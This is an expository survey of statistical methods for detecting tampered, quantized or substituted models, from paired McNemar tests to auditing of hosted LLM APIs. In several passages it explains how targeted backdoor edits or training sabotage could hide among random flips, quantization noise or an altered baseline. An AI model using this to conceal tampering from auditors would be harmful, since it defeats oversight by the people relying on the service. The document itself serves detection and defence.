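Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of answer flips from their direction. If f is the share of flips that go from wrong to right, then

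change in accuracy = answer flip rate × (2f − 1)

With a flip rate of 16%, accuracy stays the same if half of the flips are gains and falls by 12.8 points if only a tenth are. Nikolić and colleagues tested which part of this formula KL divergence tracks. They measured KL divergence for 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, and ran benchmarks on every version.

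Across all the versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Badly degraded versions accounted for most of that relationship. Among the 17 Qwen versions and 16 Devstral versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In these same groups, KL divergence still rose with the number of answer flips, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it had little relation to whether answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

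Nikolić and colleagues defined "close to the original" by a cutoff below which the correlation with scores was not significant, which made the result partly circular. But they found much the same when they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. They also tried 14 variants of the measurement, including perplexity and agreement on the top token, and none predicted scores among the closest versions. The groups are small, so a moderate correlation could still exist. A large distance is a good reason to suspect damage, but a small difference in distance between two nearly intact models is a poor guide to which is better.

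### Changes confined to rare inputs

The studies that relate distance to flips examined compression and random noise, neither of which was designed to change particular answers. Almeida Felicio lists fine-tuning among the untested cases and warns that the results may not apply to it, because they depend on alterations that disturb a model's predictions much as random noise would.

Researchers have measured how far models move after deliberate edits to facts, but they chose inputs where they expected side effects. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* adds KL divergence to the usual test on neighbouring facts. KL divergence covers every token, so it rises when an edit to the Louvre's location makes the model place Notre-Dame in London, a change that the neighbourhood score can miss. Liu and colleagues also used KL divergence on edited models, but note that its absolute value may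 mean little to people, so they also report how many top-ranked tokens the original and edited models share.

An average over randomly chosen text can hide a targeted change. Suppose an alteration completely changes a model's prediction at one position in 100,000 and nowhere else. Average total variation is then at most 0.00001. According to Almeida Felicio's figures, ordinary 8-bit rounding changes between 0.4% and 1.7% of top tokens, which corresponds to a total variation hundreds of times as large. A checker who expected the model to be quantized could easily overlook the targeted change among the effects of rounding.

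The average distance between two models can be badly misleading, as the spam filter shows. Rounding the filter's weights changes no verdicts, but it raises the spam probability of a stranger's email with three links from 80% to 88%, a total variation of 0.08. The "orchid" edit lowers the probability for the same email from 80% to about 0.02% if the word is present, a total variation of 0.80, and has no effect on emails without the word. On a test set that never mentions orchids, the average distance from the original is therefore zero for the sabotaged filter and above zero for the harmlessly rounded one. If even one test email contained the word, the average might barely change, but a checker who looked at the largest individual differences would find the edit's effect.

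## Telling real degradation from ordinary variation

A model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, even with the same weights and random sampling turned off. To tell damage from this ordinary variation, a tester has to check whether the answers that went from right to wrong outnumber those that went from wrong to right by more than chance would explain.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

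A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token it writes, and BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

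The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of one model on one question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Software that always picks the most likely token would write a different word in each run. Every later token depends on that word, so the two replies can diverge further.

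Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). Accuracy varied most for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, equivalent to fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, it fell to zero on the competition and to 0.12 points on the larger set.

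Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads in the processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this because a graphics processor that repeatedly multiplies the same two matrices gets the same result every time. According to the post, the usual cause is a change in batch size. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

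Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the standard routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

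### How often an unaltered model's scores change

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, 2026) measured how much this variation affects benchmark scores. They tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, then repeated the test four times with the same weights. Running the same command again flipped 1.3% of the scores. Using one processor instead of eight flipped 2.4%, an older type of processor 2.7%, and different serving software 2.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 42.43% in the original run and between 42.45% and 42.58% in the others.

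When the researchers ran the same command again, 328 of the 331 flips were in competition mathematics and the other three were in a test of following instructions. No scores changed on the other four benchmarks. The two benchmarks with flips both require written replies, in which one changed token can alter everything after it. Because flip rates differ so much between benchmarks, a tester needs to measure the normal rate for each one separately.

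Small benchmarks can also show misleading changes in accuracy. Changing the serving software lowered accuracy on the 541 instruction-following questions by 0.9 points, a net loss of only five correct answers.

### Comparing two models question by question

Kübler and colleagues use a version of the test Quinn McNemar published in 1947 to tell real losses from chance. The test first sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether each of the two models answered them correctly. In an invented example, the original model gets 9,000 of 10,000 questions right.

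| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 8,940 | 60 |
| Original model wrong | 35 | 965 |

The original model's accuracy is (8,940 + 60)/10,000, or 90.00%, and the altered model's is (8,940 + 35)/10,000, or 89.75%. The 8,940 questions that both models got right cancel out in the subtraction, and the 965 that both got wrong add to neither figure. The fall in accuracy therefore depends only on the L = 60 losses, which only the original got right, and the G = 35 gains, which only the altered model got right. It equals (L − G)/N, which is 25/10,000, or 0.25 percentage points.

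If the alteration did not change the model's true accuracy, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Each flip then moves L − G up or down by 1 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1. The variances of separate flips add up, so the standard deviation of L − G is √(L + G), and the tester can calculate

z = (L − G)/√(L + G)

Here z is 25/√95, or about 2.6. McNemar's statistic is the square of this number, (L − G)²/(L + G), or about 6.6.

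Kübler and colleagues calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using the approximation. The chance of at least 60 heads in 95 tosses is the sum of C(95, k)/2⁹⁵ for every k from 60 to 95, where C(95, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 95. The sum is about 0.007. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the altered model is really no worse.

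A tester who compared the two accuracies as if each model had answered a different set of questions would miss the loss. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.30 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 points, and z is 0.25/0.42, or about 0.6. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large more than a quarter of the time. This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both models answered the same questions, and a difficult set lowers both scores.

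The paired test is less sensitive when there are many flips. If the net loss is still 25 answers but consists of 515 losses and 490 gains, the p-value is 0.22. The test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real loss, therefore depends on the flip rate as well as on the size of the loss and the number of questions. Kübler and colleagues point out that calculating how many questions are needed to detect a given drop requires knowing the flip rate.

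The test is also one-sided, so it detects only drops in score. Someone who suspects tampering may care about gains too, since altered models sometimes score better than the originals. A two-sided test covers both and doubles the p-value in the example to about 0.014.

When a model samples its words at random, testers often ask each question several times, but they must not count the repeats as new questions. If a tester asked every question four times, got the same answers each time and counted them all, the table would show 240 losses and 140 gains, and the p-value would drop below one in a million without any new evidence. Kübler and colleagues average each model's score on each question. They then choose at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' averages. They repeat this many times and count how often the swapped data show a loss as large as the real one.

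### Which changes lowered accuracy

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to 13 compressed models. The table shows some of their results, with the rerun of the unaltered model for comparison. A language model's cache stores intermediate values for the text the model has already processed.

| Model and change | Losses | Gains | Flip rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
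| Llama 8B, same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0 | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | 4.2 | −0.61 | 0.000013 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 4.2 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The 8-bit cache lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.79 points, which is 4.2 standard errors in the paired test. The same drop would have been about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores had been independent. The 8-bit floating-point version had nearly as many flips, but they were split almost evenly between gains and losses, and the test found no loss of accuracy.

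Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests make it possible to confidently attribute even a 0.3-point drop to real degradation. Their evidence, a 0.29-point drop in the 70B model, is not very strong. Among 13 models, one p-value as low as 0.025 would not be surprising even if none had become worse. A real loss in the 70B model is more plausible, though, because the same kind of change clearly made the smaller model worse.

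The test also can't identify the cause of a loss. A 4-bit version of the 70B model lost 39 points. The loss was much smaller when the researchers ran the model with different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the original software.

### Combining several benchmarks

The p-values in the table come from pooling, which adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large test. Pooling works best when an alteration causes small losses everywhere. If the alteration affects only one benchmark, random flips in the others can hide the loss.

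Kübler and colleagues offer two other ways to combine results. One, the largest-drop test, takes the highest z across the benchmarks. With several benchmarks, one will often look bad by chance, so a computer repeatedly simulates a coin toss for each flip and records how often the highest simulated z is at least as large as the observed one.

Fisher's method, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks:

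χ² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

Fisher's method sums −2 ln(p) over the benchmarks. If no benchmark has a real loss, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.056, which is stronger evidence of damage than either gives alone. In simulations, Fisher's method was a compromise between pooling and the largest-drop test. Pooling was more sensitive to losses spread over all benchmarks, and the largest-drop test was more sensitive to a loss in just one.

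The three methods can give different results. For a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, while the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave about 0.013. This version had 17 losses and 4 gains on a set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions, but those 21 flips hardly affected a pool of more than a thousand.

Kübler and colleagues suggest reporting a loss if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This could raise the rate of false alarms to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. To guarantee a rate of at most 5%, a tester would have to lower the threshold to 0.017. The version with 8-bit weights would still fail at that threshold, but the 70B model with the 8-bit cache would pass, since its three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076.

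### The dispute over flips

Dutta and colleagues introduced answer flips as a measure of how far compression moves a model from the original. Kübler and colleagues object that Dutta's team called accuracy differences of up to 2 points negligible without calculating whether chance could explain them. With enough questions, a much smaller loss can be statistically significant. Kübler and colleagues also object that Dutta's team overlooked the flips that occur in unaltered models.

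To show the difference, Kübler and colleagues took two rules of thumb from the wording of the earlier paper by Dutta and colleagues, who had not proposed either figure as a formal test. One rule counts a model as degraded if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, the other if at least 5% of its answers flip. The flip rule would reject the 8-bit floating-point version of the 8B model, which had no detectable loss, while the 70B model with 8-bit integers would pass both rules despite a clear loss.

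The two groups were also asking different questions. Dutta and colleagues wanted to know whether a compressed model could replace the original without users noticing a difference. For that purpose, a change matters even if the new answers are equally good on average. When they read Llama 2 70B's replies to open-ended prompts, they also found that the compressed versions made more mistakes and were worse at following instructions, although benchmark accuracy was about the same. They acknowledge that this judgment was subjective, but benchmark accuracy can't be used to check it because it doesn't measure the quality of a conversation.

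Kübler and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a model had become less accurate on a given set of tests. The total number of flips isn't enough to tell, because accuracy falls only when more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Kübler and colleagues also argue that flips have no natural baseline. Losses and gains should be equal if accuracy has not changed, but no single flip rate should hold for every unaltered model. A tester can still measure a baseline for a particular model and setup. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision-making models, describes work in which Blagojevich and Sunderland reported only the flips that quantization caused beyond those from restarts, different software and different batch sizes.

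The result for the 8-bit floating-point version supports both groups. Its flip rate of 8.7% is at least three times the rate in any rerun of the unaltered model, so its behaviour did change, but it did not become measurably less accurate.

### Small targeted changes among random flips

Random flips can hide a targeted alteration. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that someone alters a model so that it gets eight more questions wrong out of 10,000, and that 1.3% of the scores would have flipped anyway, as in Kübler and colleagues' rerun of the same command. The random flips add 65 losses and 65 gains, for a total of 73 losses and 65 gains. The p-value is about 0.28, which is no reason to suspect tampering. With this many random flips, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only with about 22 targeted errors. If the altered model were also quantized, and quantization flipped 9% of its scores, about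 52 targeted errors would be needed.

One remedy is to remove the random flips by running both models on software that always adds in the same order. The eight targeted errors would then be the only flips, and the p-value would be 1/2⁸, or about 0.004. The tester would hardly need a p-value, because no answer should change if the weights and arithmetic are identical. This remedy requires control over the hardware and software that run both models.

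Sorting the questions by topic can also help. If all eight errors are among 100 questions about vaccines, the tester might find eight losses and one random gain on that topic, which has a p-value of about 0.02. The largest-drop test would give about the same p-value even for 100 topics of this size, if the random flips were evenly spread, because most topics would have only one or two flips, too few for such a lopsided result. The paired test can thus pick out a topic whose accuracy of 82% would not have looked unusual by itself. But if quantization caused about nine flips in every topic, the vaccine topic would no longer stand out, because a few topics would look just as lopsided by chance.

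Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the paired test for compressed models by removing questions whose scores are unlikely to flip, but this could make targeted tampering harder to find. Questions on which the original and compressed models always agree don't affect the test. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with a little randomness and found 5,604 whose scores never changed. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Compression mostly changes answers that were nearly tied, but a deliberate edit can also change an answer that the original model gave confidently every time, and the shorter test would leave out many of those questions.

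### Sabotage that looks like an unlucky training run

Tampering can also cause a broad loss of accuracy small enough to pass for ordinary variation. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) interfered with the training of nine combinations of image classifier and image collection, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. Average accuracy fell by between 0.10 and 2.88 points, with a mean of 1.42. They conclude that such a loss looks like normal variation between training runs unless someone compares it with a controlled, untampered run.

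This was truer of some of the nine combinations than of others. In one, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 94.6%, well within the variation between untampered runs. In another, it fell from 91.8% to 89.2%, although untampered runs varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. An owner who had trained that classifier several times would have noticed the loss, but one who had trained it only once would have had nothing to compare it with and might have blamed poorly chosen training settings.

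Even with one untampered run for comparison, the paired test would not settle whether sabotage had occurred. Suppose two honest training runs produce classifiers whose accuracy differs by half a point on 10,000 images, with exactly one classifier correct on 600 of them. The one-sided p-value is about 0.02, and the test is right that one classifier is slightly better, but the difference came from the random seed. To tell whether the training was at fault, the owner would need several runs of both the suspect and the untampered training.

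## Checking a model that can only be queried

Comparing two models question by question is harder when one of them runs on someone else's computers. Suppose a company trains an image classifier and uploads it to a cloud provider, which runs it for the company's customers. The company can use its original to work out the correct output for any image, but it sees the hosted copy only through the provider's replies.

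The company would learn little from comparing labels on ordinary images, because a backdoored classifier labels nearly all of them as the original does. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) instead looks for a handful of images whose outputs would change after almost any alteration of the weights.

### Sensitive inputs

A sensitive input is a test input chosen because the model's output for it is likely to change when the weights change. To find one, a tester uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes.

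The spam filter's gradient gives the rate at which the spam probability, p, changes with each weight. That rate is p(1 − p) times the input the weight multiplies. For example, an email from a stranger with two links and the word "orchid" has a score of 0.6, so p is about 65%. The rate for the "orchid" weight is then 0.65 × 0.35 × 1, or about 0.23, so lowering that weight by 0.1 lowers the probability by about 2.3 percentage points.

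Without the word, the rate is zero, and changing the "orchid" weight cannot affect the email. With the word and ten links, p is 99.9% and the rate is only about 0.0009. Lowering the weight by 1 would move the email with two links to the inbox but leave the email with ten in the spam folder. A sensitive email must therefore use the weight and be near the filter's cutoff. The owner can find such an email by examining the original filter, without knowing which weight an attacker will change.

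He and colleagues measure the sensitivity of an input x by adding up the squares of all these rates:

S(x) = Σ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here W stands for the weights, fᵢ is the model's i-th output (such as the probability of one label), and the sum runs over all outputs. The formula approximates the change in an output as its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, which is roughly right for small alterations. A program creates a sensitive image by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary one step by step to increase S, stopping before the image looks noticeably different. In their experiments, He and colleagues calculated S only for the last layer of weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

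One image is rarely enough to check a model, because if a unit inside the network outputs zero for that image, the weights that carry its output onward have no effect, just as the "orchid" weight has none on emails without the word. He and colleagues therefore selected sets of images that together activated as many units as possible. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of the 4,096 units in a layer of a face-recognition model.

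### The face-recognition and stop-sign experiments

The researchers then altered several classifiers and checked whether the selected images exposed the change. They counted a change as detected if the altered classifier labeled at least one image differently than the original did. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the change was detected.

| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
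|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan (a backdoor) in a face-recognition model | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs mislabelled as any other sign | 87.7 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Stop signs mislabelled as a 100 km/h limit | 97.9 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights of a small picture classifier cut from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 99.1 |

For the classifier that gave stop signs arbitrary wrong labels, two ordinary images exposed the change in only 10.6% of trials. That implies each ordinary image had about a 5.5% chance of revealing it, so the company would need around 145 of them to match two sensitive ones. It could use fewer by sending one clear picture of each type of sign, since the classifier recognized just over 40 types and got nearly every stop sign wrong. This method would not work for the trojan unless the company knew its trigger.

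These percentages come from 10,000 repeats of the test with different choices of images, but He and colleagues list only one trojan for the face-recognition model. A similar trojan in another network might be easier or harder to expose.

Preparing the images requires the original weights, but the check itself requires only the labels returned for fewer than ten queries. Extra information in the replies can reduce the number of images needed. When the face-recognition model returned its three most likely labels, a single image was enough in every trial.

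He and colleagues say that the method raises no false alarms, because an unaltered network always gives the same output for the same input. However, rounding differences between machines can change the output, and sensitive inputs are often near the boundary between two classes, where rounding is most likely to affect the result. A legitimate update also sets off the alarm, so the owner has to prepare new images after each update.

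### Two-sample testing of completions

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one changed reply is weak evidence that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares large sets of replies instead. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider, then tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

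Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, relies on a simple measure of similarity, which is the number of positions at which two completions have the same token. It combines three averages:

discrepancy = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the provider's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

Suppose each reply is a single token. The trusted model returns "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, while the provider's model returns each half the time. Two replies from the trusted model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two replies from the provider's model match with probability 0.5, and so does a pair with one reply from each model. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the two models were the same, it would be zero on average.

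A tester can use a permutation test to decide whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance. The test works much like Kübler and colleagues' random swaps. It pools the two samples, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups, and counts how often the discrepancy between the new groups is at least as large as the one between the original samples.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and completions of up to 50 tokens. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median statistical power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a statistical pattern to text so that its source can be recognized). It was much weaker against a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, although the prompts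 were unrelated to code.

They then examined 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged a service only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven services failed. Chance would be expected to produce fewer than one failure at that rate, so most of the differences were almost certainly real. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

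### Low power against quantization

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later reported much weaker results when the same test was applied to models with 8-bit weights. For the smaller models, the test's power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%. Since the false-alarm rate was also 5%, the test typically flagged a quantized model about as often as an unaltered one.

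It is not clear why the two studies disagree. Both used 25 Wikipedia prompts, 50-token completions and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Cai and colleagues calculated their p-values by permutation. Gao and colleagues warn that this method can reduce power, but they had found the same general pattern when they used it.

Other checks based on text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about as good as guessing. They also sent 100 prompts to several services with random sampling turned off. The replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models, so requiring an exact match is too strict. Comparing log probabilities was more sensitive to changes in the weights, but log probabilities also varied with hardware and software, and many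 services did not provide them.

### Allowing for different honest settings

Honest providers can also serve the same model with different settings. They may add a system prompt, discourage repetition, or change the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If the tester's trusted copy doesn't use the same settings, a completion test can raise a false alarm.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, both tests then had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10% of the requests with another model.

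The paper's own test measures how surprising each reply is to the claimed model. A token's surprisal is its negative log probability. The test subtracts the surprisal that the model would expect at each position, adds up the differences, and divides the total by its standard deviation:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal)/standard deviation

Different settings tend to make all of a provider's replies somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model makes some individual replies very surprising. The test first chooses the temperature that brings the z values as close as possible to zero overall, then counts the replies with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 replies from an honest provider would exceed 3, so even a few among 200 would look suspicious. The actual threshold is set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

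Across 26 services believed to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Against the main substitute in each of four test settings, power at 10% substitution ranged from 33% to 100%. Power was zero in one further case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. Each audit used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in total, and a few minutes on a graphics processor. The tester needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the surprisals, so the method cannot check a model whose developer has not released them.

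### Log-probability tracking

A customer may care less about which model a service runs than about whether it has changed since last week. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap way to find out when the service returns log probabilities. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even if the model stays the same, so the tester repeats the query and averages the values for each token. The statistic is the average distance between the old and new values:

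S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. If the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 last week and are −0.52, −1.55 and −3.05 today, S is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.04. A permutation test shows whether this difference is larger than the usual fluctuation.

One token can be enough because most alterations change many weights at once. Fine-tuning a model on conversations, for example, slightly changes even its reply to "x". In tests on the 290 altered models described earlier, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

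The paper compares methods by AUC, the probability that a test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for a year of hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Information needed | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.878 | $332 |
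| Two-sample test of completions | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Tracking log probabilities cost about a thousandth as much as testing completions and detected more of the changes. Each AUC is an average over changes of very different sizes, so a benchmark with more large changes would have produced higher AUCs for all three methods.

All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The method could also miss a change that did not affect the first token, such as a change in reply length.

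The main obstacle is that many services don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 services the researchers queried through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, only 164 (23%) returned them. The researchers also tracked 189 services from ten providers for more than four months, querying each one hourly, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

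Nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had actually changed. They did set a strict threshold, counting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

### Token-efficient change detection

The remaining services return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to monitor many of them for a few dollars a year. Their method uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely reply.

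The advantage of a tie is greater at low temperatures. A model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the software chooses the first of two tokens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the first token's lead in score. Suppose two tokens are tied, and an alteration gives the first a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of queries to notice. At 0.01, it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. If the first token had already led by 1, the same alteration would make no visible difference at these low temperatures, because the software would already choose that token almost every time.

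Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change to the weights if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there is not.

Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them fairly common. To find one, a tester sends many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Up to 2,000 prompts were enough to find at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial services. The tester doesn't need weights or log probabilities but must see the first token, so the researchers could not use two services that hid the model's reasoning.

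The tester then queries each of five border inputs 50 times and records how often each token appears. A later check queries each input three times, for 15 queries in total. The test statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over the five inputs.

If two tokens originally appeared equally often, three new replies from an unaltered model will split two to one with probability 3/4, giving a total variation of 1/6, and will all be the same with probability 1/4, giving a total variation of 1/2. The average total variation is 0.25. If an alteration breaks the tie, all three replies will be the same every time, and the average rises to 0.5.

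The figures also show why one prompt is not enough. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a previously seen token failed to appear would give a false alarm a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues derive a general limit for this rule when k tokens are tied:

probability of a false alarm ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of earlier and later queries. With two tied tokens, 50 earlier queries and three later ones, the limit is 25%. The chance that all five prompts would show unanimous replies by accident is only about one in a thousand.

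In tests on altered copies of nine open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.87 on copies altered by a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-based method would cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much, to reach an AUC of 0.88. Log-probability tracking would cost $0.14 a year, but it sends one query an hour instead of 15, so the cost per query is about the same.

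The researchers checked 53 commercial services every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. To reduce false alarms, they counted a change only if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. One change matched a public announcement that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026.

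This kind of monitoring compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so it can be used on models whose weights are secret. But if someone altered the model before the first measurement, the altered version becomes the standard for every later check.

### A limit on sensitive inputs

Inputs that respond strongly to tampering are, for that reason, different from ordinary ones. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, turned this into a mathematical bound. They define an input's sensitivity as the probability that its label changes when someone alters the model in a way drawn at random from a given collection of alterations. Let D be the average sensitivity of the specially prepared inputs minus that of ordinary inputs. Then the best possible method of telling the two kinds apart satisfies

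balanced accuracy ≥ (1 + D)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of prepared inputs and the share of ordinary inputs that the method identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

Sensitivity lies between 0 and 1, so its averages over two populations cannot differ by more than the total variation between them. The total variation between prepared and ordinary inputs is therefore at least D. The bound follows because the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, a standard result in statistics.

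Hoque and colleagues estimated D for five methods of preparing images, using 270 altered classifiers. The table shows part of their results. The first is a published version of He and colleagues' method. The second, SDBF, looks for images on which several labels nearly tie. Each figure is the percentage of images whose label changed.

| Alteration | He and colleagues' method | SDBF | Ordinary images |
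|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 30.6 | 79.4 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.01 | 21.4 | 0.2 |
| Quantization to between 8 and 4 bits | 18.8 | 66.4 | 21.1 |
| Average over six kinds of alteration | 13.0 | 49.4 | 7.1 |

For SDBF, D is 0.494 − 0.071, or 0.423, so the best possible balanced accuracy is at least 71.1%. Among 100 prepared and 100 ordinary images, that would mean identifying about 142 of the 200 correctly on average, compared with 100 by guessing. The best possible accuracy could be higher, because the two kinds of image may also differ in ways unrelated to sensitivity. A dishonest provider could exploit such differences to make the check less reliable.

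He and colleagues' method also performed much worse than the original experiments suggested. Quantization and fine-tuning of the last layer changed the labels of its images less often than those of ordinary images. This is probably because the method looks for images whose probabilities change quickly, and a probability can change a good deal without another label becoming the most likely. SDBF looks directly for images whose top labels have nearly equal probabilities. The two studies also used different networks and alterations, so the later one does not contradict the detection rates for the face-recognition and stop-sign models.

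### What a detected change means

All these tests can show that a service's outputs differ from some reference, but not why. *KBF* (2026) checks services with factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It treats a failed check as evidence that the service is inconsistent with the reference service under the tested conditions, not as proof that the provider substituted another model.

A service's answers may differ from those of a trusted copy of the model even when the weights are the same. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test companies that resell access to other developers' models. They repeatedly ask a service to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compare how often it picks each option with how often a trusted service does. A check takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For some models,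 minor changes in settings made an otherwise identical service fail the check. Miao and colleagues say the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from an added search tool or another software change.

*AgentProv* (2026) likewise reports that checks based on a model's text can wrongly flag an honest provider when the context in which the model runs has changed. It proposes checking which software tools the model chooses, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice.

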